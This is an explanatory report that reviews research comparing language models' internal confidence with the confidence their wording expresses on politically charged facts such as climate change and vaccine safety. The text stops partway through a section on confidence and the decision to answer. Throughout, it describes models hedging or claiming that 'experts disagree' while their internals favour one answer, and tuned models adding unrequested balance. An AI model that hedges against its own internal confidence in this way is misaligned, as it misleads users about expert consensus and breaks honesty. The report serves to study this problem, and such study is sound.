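# Comparing a language model's internal confidence with its hedging on politically charged facts

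## The question and the three measures of internal confidence

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by computing a probability for every possible next word and drawing from those probabilities. Besides the finished answer, researchers can examine the probabilities, the other answers the model gives when asked the same question again, and the activations, which are the internal numbers from which the model computes the probabilities. Researchers use all three to estimate how confident a model is in a claim, and some have compared that estimate with how confident the wording sounds.

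The comparison matters for politically charged facts because a model may write that experts disagree while its internals favour one answer. No published experiment appears to have applied all of these methods to both charged facts and matched neutral ones. The evidence comes from separate studies, some using political questions and others using trivia quizzes.

### Charged factual questions

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) uses a claim such as "human activity is the main driver of warming since 1950" as an example of something a model should assert plainly, because the scientific consensus behind it is explicit and well documented. Americans are still divided over it. In a March 2026 survey of 3,524 US adults (Pew Research Center, 2026), 48 percent attributed the warming mostly to human activity, according to a summary by the National Center for Science Education, *The latest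 Pew Research Center survey on climate change*. The share was three-quarters among Democrats and Democratic leaners but only 21 percent among Republicans and Republican leaners.

A second claim is that routine childhood vaccines are safe. Parts of the left and parts of the right have doubted this at different times. Cheon groups vaccine safety with climate change, as topics with a strong consensus and well-catalogued myths.

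Hedged answers to the two might read like this (the wording is illustrative):

- "The causes of recent warming remain a subject of debate. Some experts point to human activity, while others emphasise natural cycles."
- "Many people consider childhood vaccines safe, but others have raised concerns, and views on this topic vary."

The vaccine answer is true but useless. The warming answer is worse because it misrepresents expert opinion. According to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind*, about one in five Americans already wrongly think that scientists disagree a lot about whether warming is happening, and such an answer would reinforce that belief.

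It is unclear how often models write such hedged answers. Cheon collected 135,000 single-turn responses from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on climate, vaccines and evolution, varying how sceptical the user sounded. On climate, false balance stayed near the bottom of the scale at every level of scepticism. When the user pushed back, Llama's use of consensus-asserting language roughly tripled, and Qwen softened its tone but kept its position. However, Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened under the same pressure, and its statements of climate fact weakened over five turns of mounting scepticism. The hedged answers above therefore show a possible behaviour, but a given model may not produce them.

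In this report, a *charged factual question* is one that evidence can answer but on which political camps give different answers, so the answer is also a political signal. For example, coders in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) labeled "Yes" as liberal and "No" as conservative for the question of whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense.

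The comparison should exclude two kinds of question. The first depends on what people value, such as whether a government should tax carbon. A model that lays out several positions on such a question is not hedging on a fact, which is why Cheon analysed value-laden items separately. The second kind is factual, but the evidence is thin or mixed, such as how many jobs a modest rise in the minimum wage eliminates. "Economists disagree" is a correct answer to that question, so if a model's internals strongly favoured one answer, the error would be in the internals rather than the hedging.

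### Hedging, refusing and evading

*Hedging* is wording that weakens commitment to a claim. A model can hedge by stating the claim less strongly, as in "It is likely that human activity is the main cause." It can also replace the claim with one about experts, such as "Experts disagree about the cause," which can be false.

Political scientists have long classified the ways politicians fail to answer questions, and a recent computing competition turned their categories into a scheme for labelling question-and-answer pairs from US presidential interviews between 2006 and 2023. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains that each reply gets one of nine detailed labels, which are grouped into three tiers: clear reply, ambivalent, and clear non-reply. If a model were asked whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming, the scheme would sort its answers roughly as follows. The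 answers are illustrative, and the placing of the two hedges is a judgement call.

| Kind of answer | Example | Closest label and tier |
|---|---|---|
| Softened assertion | "Human activity is probably the main cause." | Explicit (clear reply) |
| Report of disagreement | "Experts hold a range of views on this." | General (ambivalent) |
| Deflection | "What matters is that everyone can save energy at home." | Deflection (ambivalent) |
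| Refusal | "I don't discuss political topics." | Declining to answer (clear non-reply) |
| Claimed ignorance | "I don't know." | Claims ignorance (clear non-reply) |

The line between a clear reply and an ambivalent one is the hardest to draw, and hedged answers about charged facts fall on that line. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim, 2026) reports that human annotators agreed least on this distinction, with a kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), and that automatic classifiers made most of their errors there too.

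The competition calls all nine labels "evasion" labels, even the one for explicit replies. This report uses *evasion* more narrowly, to mean that a model has an answer available but doesn't give it, for some reason other than doubt about the answer. Researchers can't establish this from the reply alone. A politician who claims ignorance gets the same label whether or not he knows the answer, and finding out would take outside evidence, such as leaked memos or a confession. With a model, researchers can at least examine the computation that produced the reply.

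### From activations to words

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give a plain account of that computation. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of processing blocks then updates these lists one block after another, so that each comes to reflect its token's relation to the rest of the text. The lists at each stage are the activations. From the last block's output the model computes one score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

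p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the logit of token k, the sum is over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a setting the user chooses. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the temperature, T. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" were possible and the logit for "Yes" were 3.18 higher. The probability of "Yes" would be 0.96 at T = 1, 0.83 at T = 2, and above 0.99 at T = 0.5, though nothing inside the model would have changed. Keeling and Street argue that if any temperature is the natural one for reading these probabilities, it is the one used in training, typically 1.

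A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it continues the way such text tends to, which may mean adding another question. An *instruction-tuned model* is the same network after further training to act as an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's version of this training. Hired labelers wrote example answers and chose between competing outputs, a second model learned to predict their choices, and OpenAI then trained the language model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

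Tuning can also lead a model to hedge, or to describe experts as divided, on questions with no political charge. When OpenAI's researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the base model wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. The tuned model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed complicating factors. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the tuned model reported what "some experts believe" and what others suggest. The researchers suspected the cause was their instructions to labelers to reward epistemic humility. Developers may also ask for balance on purpose. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models lists giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default that businesses building on Claude can switch off.

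### Token probability

The most direct way to measure *internal confidence* is to put the claim as a yes-or-no question and look at the next-token probabilities before the model writes anything. In the running example, the prompt is "Is human activity the main cause of warming since 1950? Answer Yes or No", and the probability of "Yes" is 0.96. This number and all the readings for this claim below are illustrative.

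Researchers usually rescale such a figure. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies softmax to the logits of the permitted answers only. If softmax over the full vocabulary gave 0.48 to "Yes", 0.02 to "No" and 0.50 to openings such as "The" or "Experts", rescaling would give "Yes" 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96. This discards the model's tendency to hedge and keeps only its preference between the two committed answers. That suits the present purpose, but a model with a figure of 0.96 may still have an even chance of not answering in the form requested.

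Text can also be probable without being true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that for sentences of the form "The city of Paris is not in France", the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text correlated *negatively* with its truth (r = −0.63), because "France" is the obvious word to follow "Paris" even when the sentence contains "not". Asking the model to answer "Yes" or "No" about a complete statement avoids this problem. Keeling and Street's general objection still applies, however, because the probabilities are assigned to tokens, and treating them as confidence in a proposition requires an argument.

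### Sampling consistency

*Sampling consistency* is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree with, or do not contradict, a given statement. The researcher asks an open question many times at a fixed temperature and compares the answers. An open question leaves the model room to hedge. A yes-or-no question would add little, because over many draws the answer frequencies converge on the token probabilities, and about 19 answers in 20 would be "Yes".

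Suppose that of 20 free answers to the warming question, 4 assert the claim, 15 say experts disagree, and 1 denies it. Published methods would give quite different confidence scores for these answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) measures confidence as one minus the share of 20 resampled answers that contradict the claim. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by meaning and uses the share in the largest group.

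| Way of counting the 20 answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Share that assert the claim | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Share that assert it, among those that take a side | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| One minus the share that contradict it | 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 |
| Share of the largest group, whatever it asserts | 15/20 = 0.75, for "experts disagree" |

The confidence score depends on how a judge treats the 15 "experts disagree" answers. If the judge counts them as contradicting the claim, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.20. Yona and colleagues did not need to settle this, because they designed their rule for short trivia answers, such as a birth year, and excluded cases where the model gave no answer. On charged facts, the choice of rule can create or remove a gap between the confidence a model expresses in words and its internal confidence.

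*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings, without singling out one claim. It is −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the share of answers in each group, and it is zero when all answers agree. Shares of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 give 0.99 bits. A reader who saw only that figure would think the model was moderately unsure about the climate, but most of the spread is between answers that assert the claim and answers that decline to assert it.

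Sampling and token measures of confidence can also disagree on neutral questions. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describes a very small model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with no measurable uncertainty in its tokens, then gave D, A, B, D and C over five samples, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Repeated draws from a near-certain distribution should nearly all be the same, so the two measurements probably used different prompts or settings. The case is therefore weak evidence about the model, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing numbers from different set-ups.

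### Truth probes

A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The model only has to process the statement, not answer a question.

Marks and Tegmark built their probes from simple sentences known to be true or false, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the closing punctuation mark, where earlier tests had shown that information about the whole statement collects. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activations of the false sentences from the average activations of the true ones, which gives a direction θ in the space of activations. For a new statement with activations x, the probe multiplies θ and x entry by entry, adds up the products, and applies the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which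 converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

For the warming claim, a total of about 2.2 gives the illustrative score of 0.90. This score can't be read as a 90 percent probability until someone has checked such scores against outcomes, because rescaling the activations would change the score without changing the ranking of statements. When Marks and Tegmark altered activations along the direction, they could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which shows that the direction does more than correlate with the labels.

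It is less clear why training produces such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, demonstrated one possible explanation in a one-layer toy model. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so separating true from false helps the model predict what comes next. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial sentences for their main datasets, so a probe trained on statements about cities needs to be tested separately on claims about the causes of global warming.

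### Calibration and faithfulness

People often confuse two standards for judging a confidence figure. *Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. A calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the questions where it is 70 percent confident. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Yona and colleagues score faithfulness by comparing internal confidence with *decisiveness*, or how firmly the model states a claim. They use the term "unnecessary hedging" for cases where a model hedges an answer it is internally confident in. *MetaFaith* (2025) also reports calibration and faithfulness separately.

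A model can be faithful without being calibrated, and the reverse. Suppose that on 100 trivia questions a model repeats the same answer every time it is asked, states each answer flatly, and gets 45 right. It is faithful but badly calibrated. Mudgal found something close to this in Gemma3-1B, whose repeated answers hardly varied on a set of school science questions although it got only 45 percent of them right. Suppose another model says "I am about 70 percent sure" with all 100 answers and gets 70 right, while its internal confidence is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the rest. Its *stated confidence*, the figure it reports in words, is calibrated but doesn't match its internal confidence on any question, so the model is unfaithful on all of them.

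The suspicion about charged facts concerns faithfulness, which is whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence. A model with the readings above that writes "experts disagree" is hedging more than its internal confidence warrants, and this would be true even if the climate consensus were mistaken. Calibration is defined only over a set of claims, so it can't be assessed from this one.

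Calibration still matters because it affects how far an internal confidence figure can be trusted. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia and found that base models were well calibrated over the meanings of their sampled answers, as long as they answered without step-by-step reasoning. They argue that a model that was 70 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time could easily lower its training error by adjusting its confidence, so training tends to correct the mismatch. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one model family, the base model and a version tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version tuned further on human preferences.

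This is a problem here because the models people consult are the tuned ones. Even for base models, the explanation may not apply well to politically charged facts. It ties confidence to how text in the training data continues, and the text on climate or vaccines includes a good deal written by people who reject the consensus. This concern about base models is an inference, because the evaluations included no political questions.

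### Credence

*Credence* here means the probability a model assigns to a claim being true, inferred from one of these measurements. Philosophers usually use the word for a mental state, a degree of belief that helps explain what someone does. Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if the states exist, the usual techniques may fail to track them, since nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the spread of sampled answers reliably reflect a model's credence.

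*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Charged facts most directly test uniformity, which requires the representation to work the same way across subjects. A probe score of 0.90 and a "Yes" probability of 0.96 are credences in the measured sense, whether or not the model believes anything about the climate.

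## Token probabilities and stated confidence in thirty models

If a model's wording and its token probabilities differ in confidence about climate change, the model may be evading the question, or the two may differ on most topics. Telling these explanations apart requires measurements on questions with no political charge. Zhang and colleagues collected a large set of such measurements from 30 open models.

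The models came from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Sixteen were base models and 14 were instruction-tuned. Most had 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed answer options and covered grammar, paraphrase, cause and effect, general knowledge and, in one case, which altered band or film name is funny. The model gave its answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues divided the score by ten and compared it with the probability of the chosen answer, computed with a softmax over the options alone. The other two tasks, TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), called for free answers. For these, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the average confidence score with semantic entropy.

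### Association, magnitude and calibration

Two confidence figures can agree in one respect and disagree in another, so Zhang and colleagues report three comparisons. *Association* is whether the figures rise and fall together from question to question. They measure it with a correlation, where 1 means the figures move together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. *Magnitude agreement* is whether the figures are close in size. The third comparison is calibration, for which the usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

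ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

Suppose three imaginary models each answer 80 questions, with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on 20 questions each.

| Model | Stated confidence | Correct answers at the four levels | Correlation | Average gap | ECE of stated confidence |
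|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.2 above the token probability | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.6 on half the questions at each level, 0.7 on the rest, with equal accuracy in both halves | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | Equal to the token probability | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Model B has the best-calibrated scores, but they don't help in deciding which of its answers to trust. Model A's scores rank its answers in the right order, but every score is too high. Model C's stated confidence matches its token probabilities exactly, yet it is still overconfident because those probabilities are too high.

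On the task about funny names, the models were often wrong, yet their stated confidence scores followed their token probabilities fairly well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both depended on how familiar a name looked.

### What the thirty models did

Zhang and colleagues first averaged token probability and stated confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt. The correlation across all these averages was 0.48, but it was only 0.26 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. The tuned models had higher token probabilities and also reported higher confidence, so pooling them with base models produces an upward slope even if there is little slope within either group.

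The question-by-question correlation is more relevant to someone reading a single answer about vaccines. It averaged 0.135 within a task, so token probability accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in stated confidence.

| Average over settings | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a task | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and token confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
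| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| ECE of token probability | 0.13 to 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Token probability of the chosen answer | 0.57 to 0.60 | 0.88 |

Tuned models did slightly better than base models on the within-task correlation, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.054). The figure of −0.005 therefore means only that a tuned model's average token probability on a task doesn't help predict its average score on that task. It doesn't show that tuning removes the link between stated confidence and token probability on individual questions. Tuned models were clearly worse on distance and calibration.

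Results on the free-answer tasks were more mixed. Zhang and colleagues list TriviaQA results for ten pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned model had the higher correlation in nine of them. The correlation averaged about 0.40 for the tuned models and about 0.19 for the base models. On CoQA, most of the correlations were close to zero. The same model's stated confidence can therefore be fairly informative on short factual questions and almost uninformative on another kind of question.

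### Bunched scores and the lossy channel

Stated confidence and token probability can only correlate if both vary. If a model rates its confidence at 9 out of 10 for every answer, its scores have no correlation with its token probabilities. Many of the tested models came close to this. Smaller base models often gave scores around 8 or 10. In larger tuned models, the token probabilities were mostly close to 1, so they varied little. Newer versions of a model could also do worse. Between the 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the average correlation across all the Qwen models fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

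A weak correlation between token probability and stated confidence is ambiguous. A model with a token probability near 0.95 and a stated confidence score of 9 on every question would show no correlation, although the two figures nearly agree. The distance between them would be small, which is one reason to report it alongside the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a *lossy channel*, a communications engineering term for a link that drops part of what goes into it. Many different token probabilities produce the same stated score of 9, so a reader can't recover the differences. A model that uses more of the scale preserves more of the ordering of its token probabilities. In their regressions, more widely spread scores went with higher correlations but also with larger distances, because scores can spread out and still be too high.

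Confidence scores can still rank answers well enough to be useful. In a small side experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times. Plain majority voting was right 73.1 percent of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's score raised this to 78.3 percent.

Stated confidence scores also respond to things that have nothing to do with the answer. In three models, opening the prompt with praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised the average score from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut the correlation with token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised the scores. Telling the models to report their softmax probabilities made no significant difference. People probably ask about vaccines in a more emotional tone than they ask about grammar, so tone could account for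 part of any difference between the two topics.

### The first token and the written answer

Measuring a model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer options assumes that the model will choose the most probable option. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that models often chose a different one. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 questions about public issues from Pew surveys, shuffling the options ten times. They recorded which option letter was most probable as the first token, then used a trained classifier to identify which option the model chose in its written reply.

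The answer option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer on 66.2 percent of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and on 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals explain part of this. The smallest model refused up to 51.4 percent of the time and the largest less than 10 percent. A refusal usually begins with a word such as "I", so comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position does little to detect it. But many mismatches involved no refusal. When the prompt contained a sample answer of "C", the first-token method picked "C" for the largest model about 85 percent of the time, while the model's written answers were spread much more evenly.

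These models are now about three years old, so the rates are out of date, but later work has found the same weakness in newer models. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used political surveys from the United States and Germany and had ten open models predict how a described person would answer. The questions were repeated with the options reversed or with letters in place of their full wording. With the first-token method, the largest models' answers agreed across these versions with a kappa of only 0.27, compared with 0.74 when the models had to write out one of the options and 0.76 when they answered freely and then classified their own answer. Because the models were imitating other people, the result shows how stable the method is but not how the models themselves would answer.

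*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a first-token score can look normal but carry no information. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter answering the quoted question. The five numbers together had almost no probability, but rescaling their probabilities to sum to one still produced a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right. They became modestly informative when Guo and colleagues supplied the opening words of the reply ("Out of 100 such readers, about").

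They recommend checking the *option mass*, the total probability on the first tokens of the permitted answers. In the earlier example about warming, the option mass was 0.50 and rescaling gave 0.96. Probabilities of 0.00048 for "Yes" and 0.00002 for "No" would also give 0.96, although the model would almost never begin its reply with either word. Readers who see only the rescaled figure can't distinguish these cases.

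The score can be useful even when the option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also had models judge whether their own trivia answers were true. The words "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet comparing their probabilities still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in 86 percent of pairs. Researchers have to check each use of such a score against known answers.

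### What a forced choice leaves out

A forced choice prevents a model from hedging, which may be most of what it would otherwise do on political questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test has four options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and no neutral one. When the prompt didn't insist on a choice, four of the models never made one, and the most compliant model chose an option for only 76 percent of the propositions. Of 100 sampled replies without a choice, 95 included an emphatic statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 included arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals to answer.

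Most earlier researchers had avoided this problem by ordering the model to pick an option, and some thought this revealed its real views. Röttger and colleagues found evidence against that. They had two of the models write free text, such as blog posts, on the same propositions, and still told them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in prose on 19 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. If the multiple-choice answers had reflected real views, there would be no reason for all the changes to run in one direction. A habit of agreeing with listed statements, or of disagreeing in essays, explains the pattern better.

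In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that forced choices also hide indifference. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, and allowed the answers "equal" and "depends". Depending on the model, 48 to 100 percent of answers were neutral, and a forced choice would have recorded them all as preferences.

Both experiments concern opinions and values, where a neutral reply is reasonable. The case for forcing a choice is stronger on factual questions. A forced choice gives some evidence of whether a model that writes "experts disagree" has an answer available, but it also produces an answer when the model has no real lean, or when the lean comes from the format. Also asking about the opposite claim, such as whether natural cycles are the main cause of warming, would show whether a model answers "Yes" to both.

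Even a sound forced-choice test measures only which answer the model favours when it has to pick one, while in a free reply the model can hedge. We should therefore expect the two to differ on neutral questions as well as charged ones.

### Which figure is better calibrated

In tuned models, stated confidence is sometimes more accurate than token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 chat model on trivia, school science and questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 when they estimated its probabilities from its behaviour and 0.024 when it stated a probability. On the misconception questions, the errors were 0.445 and 0.350, and asking the model for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the error in its stated confidence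 to 0.198. However, Claude 1 did worse on science questions when it stated its confidence (0.265 against 0.216), and the gains for Llama 2 were inconsistent.

Token probabilities were not available for many of these models, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and compared stated confidence with the share of responses that gave the most common answer. This share measures sampling consistency rather than token probability.

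Researchers who read token probabilities directly from open models got results less favourable to stated confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' tuned models, both measures had a calibration error of about 0.29, and in base models the token probabilities were better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found stated percentages worse in all six tuned models they tested. For Llama 3.1 70B, the calibration error was 0.41 for stated percentages and 0.11 for the probability of "true" when the prompt asked whether an answer was correct. Their test was harder in one respect, because they asked for a confidence figure on every option of a multiple-choice question. A model was therefore penalised for stating high confidence in the wrong options, whereas Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model preferred.

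The prompt used when measuring token probability may explain much of the disagreement. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five tuned models on four question sets, changing only the text before each answer and keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. The same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change in prompt changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. It affected calibration far less for four of the five models when they picked a letter from listed options, a format closer to a yes-or-no question about a charged fact.

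The 2023 and 2026 findings are therefore compatible. Stated confidence did better than an estimate from ten samples in several large commercial models, and it does no better or worse than token probabilities in smaller open models. These results don't establish either measure as the correct one in general. They consistently show that tuning makes token probabilities less well calibrated, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in every pair of base and tuned models they compared.

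A model's wording can be more cautious than its token probabilities without being evasive, because those probabilities may be overconfident. Suppose a tuned model is right only 70 percent of the time when its token probability is 0.96. If it says it is "about 70 percent sure", its wording differs from its internal confidence by 0.26 but matches its actual accuracy.

### The ordinary gap

None of Zhang and colleagues' tasks was political, so their figures give a rough idea of how much stated and internal confidence differ without any political cause. A weak correlation between the two on climate or vaccine questions would be unremarkable, because the correlation is also weak on grammar and paraphrase. A moderate gap between them would be unremarkable too. If a tuned model assigned the warming claim a token probability of 0.96 and scored its answer 7 out of 10, the gap of 0.26 would be about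 the average on the neutral tasks. A score of 3 would leave a gap of 0.66, which is much harder to explain as ordinary noise.

The average gap of 0.27 is probably too lenient a threshold for well-known facts. It includes hard questions, on which a model may have a token probability of 0.5 and still report a confidence of 9. On facts that a model handles easily, both figures should be high and the gap smaller. The average also doesn't distinguish overstated from understated confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' data, higher confidence scores went with larger gaps, which suggests that many of the gaps came from overstatement, whereas the suspicion about charged facts is that models understate their confidence.

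Ordinary gaps can also be qualitative. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probability that a fair die lands on a given face, and had them complete sentences such as "The die lands on face". Models that correctly answered one in six still put far too much probability on the completion "1". Evasion is an unlikely explanation, because dice are not a sensitive topic. As with the sentences about Paris, the probabilities probably reflect which words tend to come next in text.

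Wang and colleagues also tested the same models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, which allows a comparison of political and neutral questions. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the first token and the written answer disagreed on 66.2 percent of the opinion questions and 51.4 percent of the exam questions. For the largest, they disagreed on 13.3 and 13.2 percent. The comparison is rough because the instructions may have differed between the two sets, but it suggests that political content added about 15 points in the small model and almost none in the large one, so the opinion questions alone would overstate the effect of politics.

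A better test would pair each charged claim with a neutral one for which the same model has a similar token probability, use the same prompt format for both, and compare the gaps between token probability and stated confidence. If the gap were 0.40 for the warming claim and 0.25 for a claim about the boiling point of ethanol, at most 0.15 could be due to politics. Researchers need to repeat the neutral half of the test for every new model, since Zhang and colleagues' figures come from small open models and changed noticeably between versions of the same family. They also need to repeat it for prose answers, because a score out of ten is easy to compare with a probability, but they have to judge how much confidence a phrase like "experts disagree" expresses.

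## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

When someone asks a model how sure it is that human activity caused recent warming, it replies with a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". These replies match token probabilities poorly, for two possible reasons. The model may produce a plausible number that has little connection to anything it computed while answering. Or the number may depend on an internal signal that token probabilities capture badly. In that case, asking for a number could reveal confidence that a hedged answer hides.

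### Stored or computed on request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested two accounts of when a model works out its confidence. On the *stored* account ("cached retrieval" in the paper), the model automatically evaluates its answer as it finishes writing it, and retrieves the result if someone asks later. On the *on-request* account ("just-in-time"), the model evaluates its answer only when asked, by going back over the question and answer.

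Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own short answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break the model has processed its answer but not the instructions. If the activations there influence the rating, the model computed something relevant to confidence before it processed the instructions.

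Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, where the researchers work. They first tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs. The direction was the average activations for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence answers, and they added it at one token at a time. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding its opposite lowered it. Steering had the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, as one would expect if the signal forms at the line break and reaches the colon later. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers also checked that the answers contained no words such as "maybe" or "perhaps", so the direction could not simply represent cautious wording.

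The line break might instead hold a record of the answer, so that disturbing it would upset any later judgement. To test this, the researchers transplanted line-break activations from one question to another. Stated confidence fell when activations from a question the model was unsure about replaced those from one it was confident about, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Control swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts.

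The researchers then blocked the final colon from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than a control did, which counts against the on-request account. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21 percent with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, possibly because the signal also travelled through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. The stored account fits these results better, but most ratings stayed the same even with the short prompt, and the researchers describe storage as the dominant route rather than the only one. They found broadly the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

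The stored signal contains more information than the answer's token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. A weak correlation with token probability therefore doesn't show that a stated confidence is noise.

It doesn't show that the number is accurate either. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, but they used almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means a right angle). The models held usable information about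 their own accuracy but based their stated confidence largely on something else. This is compatible with the stored account, because a model can compute a poor estimate early and retrieve it unchanged later.

The way a researcher asks for a confidence rating also affects the result. When Miao and Ungar had a model solve a problem and rate itself in the same response, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. When the model only rated itself, the similarity reached +0.26. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared ratings given before and after answering in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Ratings given afterwards were usually better calibrated, especially in mathematics. These results suggest letting the model answer first and asking for a rating in a separate prompt. Even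 then, probes on the activations of Kale's open models had a calibration error 0.17 lower than the models' stated ratings on factual questions.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model could have an internal confidence signal and still not use it when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with a four-stage task using 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

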